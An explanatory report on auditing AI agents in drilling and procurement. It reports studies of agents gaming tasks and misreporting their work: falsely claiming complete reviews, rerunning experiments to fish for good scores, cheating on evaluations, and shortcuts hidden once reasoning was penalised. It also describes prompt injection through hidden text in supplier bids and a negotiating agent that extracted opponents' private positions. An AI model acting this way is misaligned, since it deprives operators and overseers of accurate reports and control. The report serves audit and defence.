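Researchers test faithfulness by planting something that could change a model's answer and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. The hints included an answer suggested by the user and clues in the metadata. They changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and faithful reasoning would have acknowledged the hint in each one.

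The best model acknowledged the hint in 89.9 percent of its cases, and the worst in 39.7 percent. When the hint was the user's own suggestion, the models acknowledged it 53.9 percent of the time overall. An engineer who types "I'm thinking 12.5" might therefore get 12.5 back, with reasoning that mentions only gas and pore pressure. Young extended a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

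These rates depend partly on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same cases by three methods, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A small difference between two models' scores is therefore a poor reason for a buyer to choose one over the other.

The reasoning was still much more informative than the answers. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts, but in only 28.6 percent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. In 55.4 percent of its cases, the reasoning contained an acknowledgement but the answer did not. Keywords are a crude measure, because a text can mention a hint without stating that the model relied on it. But the gap is large enough that an operator loses useful evidence if the vendor supplies only the answers.

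Multiple-choice questions may also make reasoning look less faithful than it is in longer work, because a model can often answer them without writing out any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether an agent's actions depend on its reasoning. Two small models had to decide whether to move files, some of which were locked. They moved no locked files when they used their own reasoning. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text written for an unlocked file, the models moved the locked file in 43 of 114 and 41 of 104 cases. The written reasoning affected what the agents did, although most swaps didn't lead to the wrong move. In drilling, reasoning that works through a density calculation is therefore probably more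 trustworthy than a few sentences supporting a number the model could have copied.

Even when a model uses its reasoning, the conclusion may not follow from it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play poker in a simulator that supplied a correct move for every decision. In 13.9 percent of decisions, the agent misapplied a rule it had stated itself, almost always by being too cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate to 6.8 percent. With mud weight, erring in either direction is unsafe. An engineer can catch this kind of error without access to the model by applying the agent's stated rule to its stated figures.

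Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's safety work on that model, which included an analysis of a small training run where a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to get a high score without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

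In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty suppressed them. The run was not part of any production model. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report, quotes Google's policy of not training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. If an oil company customizes an agent by training it until its reasoning no longer mentions skipping a pressure test, the agent may still skip the test.

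### Final reports that overstate the work

People often read only the report at the end of a job. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, including computer code and mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for the models to read in full, and nobody instructed the agents to deceive. An agent received credit for a file if the agent's tool results included even one line unique to that file.

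Even by that lenient standard, the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

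An auditor could use this method on a drilling agent. If the agent claims it reviewed 53 daily reports, software can count how many appear in its tool results, and the auditor doesn't need to know why the agent skipped any.

Selective reporting is harder to catch. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method that could match a recent human one. Neither came close, and both reran nearly identical experiments, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all.

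Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so checking them sentence by sentence might not have exposed the problem, but the transcripts did. A drilling agent could mislead an engineer in the same way by running a pressure model 20 times with different friction settings and reporting only the run that made 12.5 look safe.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3 percent of the unfaithful claims it classified overstated success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had sent its work to the wrong place. The tests were evidence that the code worked, but not that the agent had finished the job.

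Even an honest report leaves out most of what an agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's final report referred to about one in 11 of its actions. A summary is supposed to be short, so this isn't necessarily a fault. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than its actual work. An agent that planned to check the latest pressure test but didn't might still write a report implying that it had.

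All these experiments involve software or AI research, so the rates may be different for drilling agents. The results are still a good reason to check agents' reports against the activity record. Reading the record takes time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes more than a hundred hours of work on the logs of two agent runs. A second language model could help read the record, but it may accept claims that the record doesn't support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts on 99 claims with their own hand coding. They found 63 of the claims unsupported by the log, and the model accepted 37 of those.

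### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools analyze activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. One such tool is a probe, a small program trained to detect a particular piece of information in the activations. If a probe detects that an agent will recommend 12.5 before the agent has written anything about pore pressure, the reasoning that follows probably did not determine the recommendation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 experiment in which probes revealed models that settled on an answer early but kept generating reasoning.

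A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations without showing that the model used it. To test whether it did, researchers alter the activations and see whether the output changes. These tests can answer narrow questions, such as whether a user's suggestion influenced the answer, but they don't yet give an engineer a complete account of how a large model arrived at a mud weight.

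They also require access that most customers lack. Lu's agent sends its requests to OpenAI over the internet, so OpenAI could examine the activations but Lu can't. Google has full access to its own models, and *Gemini 4 Argon* lists probes among that model's safeguards. An operator can get similar access by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and running it on its own computers. It would still need specialists to use the tools, and the open-weight model might be less capable.

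### What a record has to hold

For most investigations, a complete activity record will be more useful than a probe. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' work, recommends recording which tool the agent chose, what inputs it supplied, what the tool returned, and how the result affected later steps. Software can log the first three, but someone has to infer the fourth. For example, to learn whether a gas reading affected the recommendation, an engineer can change the reading and run the agent again.

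To reconstruct the mud-weight recommendation, an investigator would need the following:

| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and full instructions | A vendor can change the model without changing the product's name |
| Sensor data as received, with the time of arrival | Someone may have corrected a reading later, or it may have reached the agent too late |
| Retrieved documents, with the passages the agent read | The pore pressure of 12.2 may come from the wrong well or an outdated report |
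| Every tool call, with its inputs, full result and software version | The friction calculation may have used the well's length instead of its depth |
| The model's reasoning, marked as complete or summarized | A summary may leave out the step that mattered |
| What people saw on the screen, and every approval, refusal and override, with names and times | The crew may have approved something other than what the agent first recommended |

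The record should show the settings the agent actually used. If OpenAI's service rejects a setting that controls how much the model reasons, TADI switches to a different one for all later calls. If TADI can't search by meaning, it searches for exact words instead, so a search for "stuck pipe" may miss a report that describes a "tight hole". Neither change would be obvious from the final answer.

Full text takes up little storage. The result that listed the 119 problems would be about 12 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Sensor data take far more space, but the agent's record can point to a copy in the rig's archive if nobody can alter that copy. The agent shouldn't be able to edit its own record either. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), independent file-system logs showed actions that agents had omitted from their final reports or falsely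 denied.

### Why running the agent again may give a different answer

With a good record, an investigator can try to replay the decision by giving the agent the same inputs. A conventional tool should return the same result, but a language model may not.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most probable piece, but small differences in how computers round numbers can reverse the order of two nearly equal options. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite studies showing that models at zero temperature still give varying results, and that a vendor's model can change while its address stays the same for customers.

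When an agent is rerun, one changed word can lead to a different tool call, which returns different data and changes everything that follows. If each of 10 steps has a 98 percent chance of coming out the same, the whole sequence has only an 82 percent chance of repeating. The vendor may also have withdrawn the old model, or the database may contain reports that didn't exist when the agent made its recommendation.

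An investigator can reduce these differences by supplying the stored tool results instead of running the tools again. Repeating the run many times also shows how typical the original recommendation was. If 95 of 100 runs recommend 12.5, it was typical of that model with those inputs. If only 10 do, the crew received an unusual answer, and other engineers may have received equally unpredictable advice. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove why the model chose 12.5 the first time, so the investigator should use the replays to test what the agent tends to do and treat the original record as evidence of what happened.

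### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) compares several levels of access. An auditor with query-only access can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. An auditor with access to the weights (the model's parameters) can also examine activations, retrain the model to bring out hidden behaviour, and search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail. Documentation, such as descriptions of the training data and the developer's own test results, helps the auditor decide what to look for.

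An auditor who can only query the agent can still test many of its drilling recommendations. They can raise the gas reading in small steps to see when the recommended mud weight changes, or add an irrelevant opinion from a manager to see whether the agent follows it. But the auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and may never find a rare combination that causes a dangerous answer. Queries also can't reliably show whether the vendor trained the model on the same wells it later used for testing. The vendor's training records could show this, and an operator could use them more easily than the model's billions of parameters.

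Vendors have reasons to limit access, since model weights are valuable and documents may contain other customers' data. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce these risks, such as letting auditors work with a model through a controlled connection or on the developer's premises.

Access to a model's unedited reasoning doesn't guarantee a clear result. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the evaluator METR had this access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. It estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and of more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR didn't consider any of its figures reliable.

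### Audit rights in the vendor's contract

An operator has the most influence over access before it signs a contract. Regulators may also require logging, but a contract can cover details that general rules leave out.

The operator first needs the record itself, so the contract should let it receive the items in the table above in a format that other software can read, and keep them after the contract ends. The retention period should depend on the decision. A few years may be enough for a drilling parameter, but records about casing may matter for decades. After an accident, the vendor should have to suspend all routine deletion and preserve the model version that was in use.

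The contract should also require notice before the vendor changes the model, its instructions or its tools, since vendors don't always give it. The operator needs enough time to run its stored test cases on the new version, and the right to stay on the old one if the results are worse. For urgent security fixes, the vendor could give notice immediately afterwards.

An audit clause is more useful if it specifies what the auditor can do. The operator could ask for a separate copy of the system for an independent auditor to test, access to the vendor's own test results and known failures, and interviews with the engineers who built the system. It could also ask whether the vendor rewarded or penalized the model for its written reasoning during training. A confidentiality agreement can protect trade secrets, but it shouldn't let the vendor veto the auditor's findings or keep them from a regulator.

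A vendor can't grant access it doesn't have. Kwantis, for example, builds on OpenAI's language models, so a contract with Kwantis alone wouldn't entitle an operator to inspect the weights. The operator can ask its vendor to obtain matching rights from the model's developer, though a small vendor may have little bargaining power. The vendor can at least store everything it sends to the model and receives back. If it refuses, the operator can choose another supplier or restrict the agent to work that engineers can check independently, such as searching old reports.

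## How a purchasing agent's choice can be audited

Companies required reasons for purchases long before they used AI agents. An order for casing passes through several people, and most of them leave a document that an auditor can compare with the next one. The choice of supplier is harder to audit because it depends on the company's priorities, so no calculation like the one for mud density can settle it.

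### From requisition to delivery

A purchase starts with a requisition, which is an internal request such as one for 200 lengths of casing by March 3. Pactum (2026) sells a purchasing agent that checks whether a request is complete, follows company policy, uses a preferred supplier and matches the approved price list. If a request fails a check, the agent can alert the buyer or correct the request itself. Automatically correcting a cost code does little harm, but changing the grade of steel could endanger a well. The auditor therefore needs both the engineer's original request and the version the agent passed on.

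An agent might also recommend how much to order. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested several models on a problem in which a seller must order stock before knowing demand. In one version, the best order was 225 units when running out was costly and 75 when leftovers were costly. GPT-4o ordered an average of 176 in the first case and 169 in the second, so it hardly responded to the difference. People ordered 177 and 134. An agent that did the same as GPT-4o would order too few of the seals whose shortage can stop a rig and too many of the less critical ones. GPT-4o is an old model, but an operator can easily repeat the test on a newer one.

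The company then decides which suppliers qualify and whether each offer meets the technical requirements. At SIBUR, a Russian petrochemical company, specialists spent up to 80 percent of their technical review time asking suppliers for missing information, such as product certificates or proof of past deliveries. SIBUR's agent now compares each offer with the specification, finds gaps and contradictions, and drafts questions for the supplier. The company runs about 8,000 purchasing procedures a year and reports that the first check has become seven times faster, according to CNews' *СИБУР в семь раз ускорил технический анализ предложений поставщиков с помощью ИИ* (2026). The article gives no figure for discrepancies the agent missed. An auditor could measure that by planting known errors in old offers.

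The next step is to score the bids. Valiance Solutions, an Indian software company, reports that its system has processed more than 16,000 bids at one of India's largest state-owned oil companies, including over 500 for a single tender. *Valiance Solutions Launches Tender Intelligence*, an announcement in The Tribune, gives an accuracy of over 98.7 percent but doesn't define it. This could mean that the system judges 98.7 percent of individual requirements correctly. If so, and if each bid has to meet 20 requirements and the errors are independent, the system would make at least one error on about 23 percent of bids, or 115 out of 500. The system cites evidence for each judgment, so a reviewer can look up the passage behind a rejection.

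Software can also collect competing quotes and negotiate. Phillips 66, an American refining company, has used Arkestro's purchasing software since June 2026 to gather more than 32,000 quotes for about $96 million of spending, according to dpa-AFX's *Phillips 66 Expands Arkestro Procurement Platform After Initial Success* (2026). The purchases were for refineries, pipelines and lubricants rather than wells. The companies say they identified savings but don't give an amount. Arkestro (2026) lists Chevron as a customer and Aramco Ventures, the investment arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, as an investor.

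MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that the shipping company Maersk used older negotiation software for $1 billion of annual spending and saved 7 to 8 percent compared with manual negotiation. The research covered online auctions as well as chatbots, so the saving is weak evidence about language-model agents.

The terms of a purchase often keep changing after someone approves the award and the company places the order. SourceDay (2026), whose customers are manufacturers and distributors, reports that its software identified 597,000 supplier-proposed changes as eligible for automatic handling and carried out 52,000 of them, about 9 percent, without manual intervention. Buyers set the limits, and common recommendations were to accept a lower price, a small price increase, or a delay of less than seven days. SourceDay says automated changes went through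 about 30 hours faster but doesn't say how many were mistakes.

Small changes can also add up. Five price increases of 2 percent raise the price by 10.4 percent, and three delays of six days make a delivery 18 days late, even if every change was within its limit. An auditor should compare the final terms with the original order, not just with the previous version.

Oil and gas operators have published less about purchasing agents than vendors have. Equinor (2026) says it mostly uses traditional machine learning on its operational data, with agents as tools for its staff. It lists seismic interpretation, wells and facilities as its main uses. ADNOC made more than 8,000 awards in 2026 and plans to shorten its tendering by 40 percent, but Gulf News' *ADNOC promises 40 percent shorter tenders* (2026) attributes the shorter tendering to a new purchasing strategy and doesn't mention AI. Enverus,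 which sells software to the industry, expects agents to be useful first for flagging inconsistent prices and work outside the approved scope, which leaves the decision with a person.

Adoption is further along among large companies in general. PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* (2026) cites a survey in which 25 percent of US firms with at least $1 billion in revenue were using generative AI at some stage from ordering to payment, and another 48 percent were considering it.

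### When two bids nearly tie

Suppose an operator buying casing gives price a weight of 0.5, delivery 0.3 and quality 0.2, and an agent scores each bid out of 10 on all three. Supplier A gets 9 for price, 5 for delivery and 6 for quality. Supplier B gets 6, 9 and 8.

A = 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2

B = 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.3

B wins, but an auditor who makes small changes to the calculation soon finds that the result is fragile.

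| Change | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.20 | 7.30 | B |
| Move 0.05 of weight from delivery to price | 7.40 | 7.15 | A |
| Lower B's quality score from 8 to 7 | 7.20 | 7.10 | A |
| Disqualify a third bidder, C, which had the lowest price | 7.70 | 7.63 | A |

Each 0.01 of weight that moves from delivery to price raises A's score by 0.04 and lowers B's by 0.03, so moving 0.015 is enough to close the gap of 0.1. Few managers could explain why price should count for exactly 0.500 rather than 0.515, so whoever sets the weights can effectively choose the winner. B won fairly if the company fixed the weights before it opened the bids, but if someone changed them afterwards, the auditor should find out who did it and why.

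The quality score can also be challenged because it may change between runs. A language model that gives supplier B's documents 8 out of 10 might give them 7 on another run, which would be enough for supplier A to win. The auditor can have the model score the same documents 20 times. If supplier B's score varies between 7 and 8, the result is a tie, and a person should choose between the suppliers and state the reasons.

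The last row of the table is less obvious. Many companies calculate the price score by comparing each bid with the cheapest one:

price score = 10 × lowest price ÷ this bidder's price

Suppose C bid $900,000, A bid $1 million and B bid $1.5 million. A's price score is 9 and B's is 6, as before, and C loses on delivery and quality. If the agent disqualified C at the start, A would have the lowest price. A's price score would rise to 10 and B's only to 6.67, so A would win. An agent that misreads the certificate of a supplier with no chance of winning can therefore change which of the others gets the contract. To rule this out, the auditor has to check the rejected bids as well as the top two, unless the company scores prices against a fixed budget.

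These calculations are possible only because the agent used an explicit formula. If the operator just asks a language model which bid is best, there are no formula weights to vary, and the auditor has to infer the agent's priorities from its behaviour.

### Reordering the bids and hiding the names

Reordering the bids is one of the simplest tests. The supplier's place in the list shouldn't affect the result, but in many experiments it does. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports 14,976 trials in which agents chose between products such as headphones. The agents picked the first option 56.3 percent of the time overall, and about 65 percent of the time when little else favoured one product over the other, as is the case when two bids nearly tie.

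The direction of the bias varies between models. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 90 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35.4 points less likely to choose a product when it came first. With more closely matched products, 13 of the 17 models were still sensitive to order, and most of those favoured the option they viewed second. An operator that switches models could therefore reverse the bias without noticing.

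Telling an agent to be fair doesn't reliably remove its preference for products in certain positions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) placed agents in a mock shopping app and told some of them to ignore each product's position, but this didn't significantly reduce the effect of position. Telling the agents to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price, but they still preferred certain positions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) gives the overall result as 77 percent of choices from the top half of the listings.

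*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), however, describes an experiment in which models and people chose from lists. When the order was random and nobody could see what others had chosen, most of the models showed little position bias, and people showed more. Replacing an agent with a tired human buyer may therefore make position bias worse. An operator still has to test its own agent, because results differ too much between models and tasks to rely on a published figure, and none of these experiments involved hundred-page tenders for drilling equipment.

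With two bids, the auditor runs the agent many times in each order and keeps the results for each order separate. An agent that always picks the first bid will choose each bid half the time overall, so combined results would hide its bias and make it look undecided. Five bids have 120 possible orders, but five runs are enough to put every bid in every position once. The operator can also reduce the effect of bid order by having the model score one bid at a time and using ordinary software to calculate the final sum.

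To test for favouritism, the auditor can replace the suppliers' names with codes. If B wins under its own name and loses as "Bidder 2", the agent was using the name. That may be legitimate if the agent linked the name to B's delivery record. But a language model has been trained on far more text about a large service company than about a small local manufacturer, and might prefer the large company just because it is familiar. Swapping the names is a stronger test, because an agent that prefers A's bid under B's name is responding to the name itself. The auditor also has to remove letterheads, addresses and certificate numbers, which can identify a supplier. If past performance should count, the company can supply it as a separate score that every bidder can challenge.

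Some purchases have a correct answer, which makes it easier to test an agent. *EconEvals* (2025) includes a benchmark in which models choose a combination of deals to get the most effective set of products within a budget. The researchers know the best plan in advance, so they can tell whether a model failed because it used the budget badly or because it chose less effective products. An operator could set its agent similar problems using past orders for pipe fittings or mud chemicals.

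### Persuasion and hidden instructions in an offer

Suppliers write the documents that the agent reads, and they want to win. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* describes experiments in which researchers promoted a product with phrases such as "This product is a best seller!" or incentives such as a free second item. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the promoted product 55.9 percentage points more often on average, and GPT-4o 62.1 points more often. A buyer might reasonably respond to a free item, which is a real benefit, but an unsupported claim of popularity shouldn't count in a tender.

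*A Cue's Hidden Price* expresses such effects as a price equivalent, the price difference that would cancel out the cue. Suppose two bids for a $1 million order are identical except that one contains the phrase "trusted by leading operators". If the agent chooses that bid half the time when it costs 3 percent more, and each bid appears first equally often, the phrase is worth $30,000 to the supplier. A manager may find that figure more useful than a percentage from a bias test because it can be compared with the savings the agent is supposed to produce.

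Suppliers increasingly use language models to write their bids, which may give them an advantage with a buyer that also uses one. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of descriptions of consumer products, scientific papers and films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. The models generally favoured the items described by a language model, and did so more strongly than human judges. Better writing might explain part of the result, but a better-written bid doesn't mean the casing is better. An auditor can have a model rewrite the losing bid without changing any facts and see whether it now wins.

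Hidden instructions are more serious than flattering language. In a prompt injection, the model follows text as a command when it should treat it as information. A supplier could add white text to a white page of a PDF telling the agent to give the supplier's delivery time full marks, and the person reviewing the file would see nothing unusual.

Curhan, Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that people from over 40 countries had entered in a competition. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that one successful agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection to get its opponents to reveal their private negotiating positions. A casing buyer's agent could reveal the highest price the company would pay in the same way. Agents with a warm manner also outperformed ruthless ones, whose opponents often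 walked away, so a supplier can gain an edge by making its agent friendly.

The buyer's best protection is to limit the agent's information and permissions. Ordinary software can hold the buyer's maximum price and reject any deal above it, so the agent never receives the figure and can't reveal it. The buyer can also have one model copy prices, dates and certificate numbers from each bid into fixed fields, and pass only those fields to the scoring software. A malicious sentence in a bid could still make the model copy something incorrectly, so someone should compare a sample of the fields with the original pages. An auditor can test the whole process by planting a harmless hidden instruction in an old bid and checking whether the score changes.

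### Controls that already demand reasons

Many of the purchasing controls that companies developed to stop people from stealing also work on agents. Under separation of duties, the person who requests an item doesn't choose the supplier, and the person who chooses the supplier doesn't approve the payment. A company that gives one agent all of these tasks has removed the control, even if the activity record lists each task separately. Using several agents may not restore it, because if they share the same model, instructions and administrator, one mistake or dishonest employee can affect them all. The approval should come from someone with separate authority who sees the source documents as well as the agent's summary.

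An agent that can place orders of up to $50,000 without approval can buy $120,000 of valves through three orders of $40,000 each. This may happen without intent to deceive, for example because the requests arrived on different days. The software should add up related orders before it applies the spending limit.

In three-way matching, the company compares the order, the record of what arrived and the invoice before it pays. If it ordered 200 lengths of casing and 190 arrived, it doesn't pay for 200. This control catches many errors in quantity and price but doesn't check whether the company chose the right supplier. It also fails if an agent can edit the order. Once the agent accepts a supplier's price increase and updates the order, the higher invoice matches. The auditor needs the original order and a record of who authorized each change.

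The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of companies listed in the United States to assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work. An agent that commits the company's money becomes part of those controls, so managers need evidence that its limits and approvals operated as designed. *Chevron's CFO on why finance chiefs are defining AI's business value* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Chevron already uses AI in its audit functions to support this work. If a company uses the same model to make purchases and to check them, the model may miss its own errors.

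Anti-bribery law is especially relevant to the oil and gas industry, which signs large contracts with a few suppliers. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act requires listed companies to keep accounts that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. Under the UK Bribery Act, a company can be guilty of an offence if someone pays a bribe on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Contractors bribed executives at Petrobras, the Brazilian state oil company, in return for inflated contracts, and in 2018 the company agreed to pay $853 million to settle US and Brazilian investigations.

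A supplier can bribe the employee who configures the agent. In the casing example, that employee could change the winner by moving only 0.015 of the weight, and the scoring would still look entirely objective. A record of the weights, including who set them and when, is therefore as important as a record of the bids.

Companies also keep poor records when AI isn't involved. TNOnline's *TCU recomenda reforço de controles no trading externo da Petrobras* reports that Brazil's federal audit court recently reviewed Petrobras's foreign trading in oil and fuels and found weaknesses in how the company recorded its economic reasoning and the history of offers and counteroffers. The court concluded that this made the trades harder to trace and audit. An agent could help by storing every offer automatically, but that wouldn't explain why someone accepted an offer.

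### When a losing bidder can ask why

A private company usually doesn't owe a losing bidder any explanation. ADNOC has promised its suppliers feedback after each tender, but this is weaker than a legal right to reasons. Public buyers in India may have to defend a decision years later under the right-to-information law, and Valiance Solutions designed its bid comparisons for that purpose.

The European Union's utilities procurement directive (2014/25/EU) gives bidders stronger rights, but in the oil and gas industry it covers extraction and not exploration, which includes finding out whether a discovery is worth producing. It may therefore apply to a contract to drill a production well, but not to one for an exploration well. The contract must also exceed a financial threshold, currently a little over €430,000 for supplies and most services.

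The directive applies to public authorities, companies they control, and companies with special or exclusive rights. Private oil companies with ordinary licences generally fall outside it. Their licences give them the sole right to produce from an area, but the directive doesn't count rights that a government granted through an open procedure with objective criteria, and it lists the EU's oil and gas licensing procedure as one of these.

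Even state-controlled companies may be exempt from the EU's procurement rules where the market is competitive enough. The European Commission has exempted oil and gas production in the Netherlands, Denmark and Italy. Norway is not an EU member but applies the rules, which would cover Equinor because the state owns 67 percent of it. In 2013, however, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces the rules in Norway, exempted exploration and extraction on the Norwegian continental shelf. The rules therefore apply mainly to state-controlled producers in EU countries without an exemption.

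Where the directive does apply, the buyer normally has to publish the weight of each criterion in advance. A losing bidder whose offer was admissible can ask in writing for the characteristics and relative advantages of the winning bid, and the buyer must answer within 15 days. The bidder is then asking one of Miller's contrastive questions, namely why the other bid won instead of its own. In the casing example, the buyer can answer that B scored 9 to A's 5 on delivery and 8 to A's 6 on quality, which together outweighed A's lower price. Since A knows the weights, it can check the arithmetic and challenge the scores.

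A buyer that let a language model pick the winner directly would struggle to explain to A why it lost. If the model chose B because B's bid appeared first but justified the choice by describing B's advantages, A would not learn the real reason. An explicit formula is therefore much safer than an agent's overall judgment for purchases under the directive, and private companies have good reason to use one too.

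### When the wrong part reaches the well

A weighted score lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. If supplier D scores 9 for price, 9 for delivery and 1 for quality, its total is 7.4, which beats both A and B. That might be acceptable for office chairs, but not for casing, which has to hold back the pressure in the well.

The pressure at which casing bursts depends on its steel, and engineers estimate it with a standard formula:

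burst pressure = 0.875 × 2 × yield strength × wall thickness ÷ outside diameter

Yield strength is the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently, and the factor of 0.875 allows for walls up to 12.5 percent thinner than their stated thickness. Casing 9.625 inches across with a wall 0.472 inches thick has a calculated burst pressure of about 6,870 pounds per square inch if it is made of L80, a common grade with a yield strength of 80,000 pounds per square inch. The same casing in P110, a stronger grade with a yield strength of 110,000, has a calculated burst pressure of about 9,440.

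The two grades have the same dimensions and weigh about the same, so they are easy to confuse in a price list. Suppose the well requires casing that can withstand 8,000 psi, and an agent substitutes L80 because it is cheaper and available sooner. The order, delivery record and invoice all list L80, so the three-way match passes. Months later, the crew closes the blowout preventer on a gas kick, and the pressure beneath it climbs to 8,000 psi. The casing may burst, and gas can then escape around the outside of the pipe, where the preventer can't stop it.

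Choosing the stronger steel can also be unsafe. Some wells contain hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas that can make high-strength steel crack suddenly, especially at lower temperatures. In such a well, an agent that replaced L80 with the stronger P110 to prevent a failure could cause one. The engineer therefore has to set the requirements before the scoring begins, and the software should reject any bid that fails one of them, however cheap it is.

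Shortages can be as dangerous as substitutions. At Macondo, BP's plan called for 16 or more centralizers, devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. The supplier had only six of the preferred type in stock. After Halliburton's calculations showed that six were too few, BP flew 15 of another type to the rig. A manager decided against using them because he thought their design might cause problems, and the crew ran the casing with six. BP's own investigation later concluded that the team had mistakenly believed the wrong parts had arrived. Investigators couldn't establish whether the missing centralizers helped cause the blowout, but the purchase had left the engineers with worse choices just before a critical job.

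An agent could easily treat the same shortage as a routine change to an order, from 16 units to six. A six-day delay is harmless for most parts, but for others it could leave a rig waiting at $1 million a day, with everyone on board under pressure to continue without the missing parts. Engineers can prevent this by marking safety-critical items so that the agent can't accept any change to their specification, quantity or delivery date. Any such change would go back to the engineer who wrote the requirement. When the parts arrive, someone also has to compare the markings on the steel with the manufacturer's certificate, and test a sample if there is any doubt, because the agent had only the documents to work from.

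## Whether people catch a wrong recommendation

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person. An engineer compares the mud weight with the fracture limit, a buyer opens the certificate behind a score, and a driller takes over when the software does something strange. These safeguards work only if people notice when the software is wrong, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

### What inspectors found on the Askepott

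In March 2022, inspectors from Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, the offshore safety regulator now called Havtil, visited the Askepott, a mobile rig that the contractor KCA Deutag was running for Equinor on the Oseberg field. They were studying automated drilling control, in which software runs parts of the drilling process while the driller monitors and can intervene. The central system was Novos, made by the equipment company NOV, which also provides a common display for programs from other suppliers. The regulator's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) draws on 14 interviews with people on the rig, at the operation centres that support it and in the safety service.

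The driller had to work with both Novos and the rig's existing control system, Cyberbase. Setting up a job could mean entering related values in each. The two systems presented the same settings, including weight on bit and drilling speed, in different ways, and they also used colour differently.

The crew said that Novos sometimes produced error messages or behaved unexpectedly, and that they could struggle to understand why. When it stopped, the cause could be hard to find, and in several modes it was difficult to return to automatic operation. They also found it hard to predict what a corrective command would do. This is particularly dangerous because a driller who spots a mistake may make it worse while trying to correct it.

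Drillers felt that Novos distanced them from the well, although it was meant to give them a better picture of it. Some said they lost their "feel" for the well, or found it harder to "remember" when they monitored the work instead of doing it. This weakens the knowledge of the well that Markussen and colleagues want crews to fall back on when software fails.

The crew switched to manual mode when they doubted the system, but also when Novos was too slow to meet their performance targets, so the rig changed modes often. Some targets were set for individual tasks, to two decimal places, in metres per hour or in minutes, and managers reviewed progress every morning. People aboard knew little about the risks of changing modes, and KCA Deutag had cancelled a planned measure on the subject.

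Inspectors saw many alarms in Novos that had been active for a long time without anyone acknowledging them. Programs from other suppliers couldn't use the Novos alarm system, so if one of them detected a dangerous fault, the driller depended on a phone call from shore to learn of it. KCA Deutag checked its alarms once a year by sampling one week, but its standard didn't require the rig to be drilling that week. Even so, the latest check found more standing alarms than the company's limit allowed.

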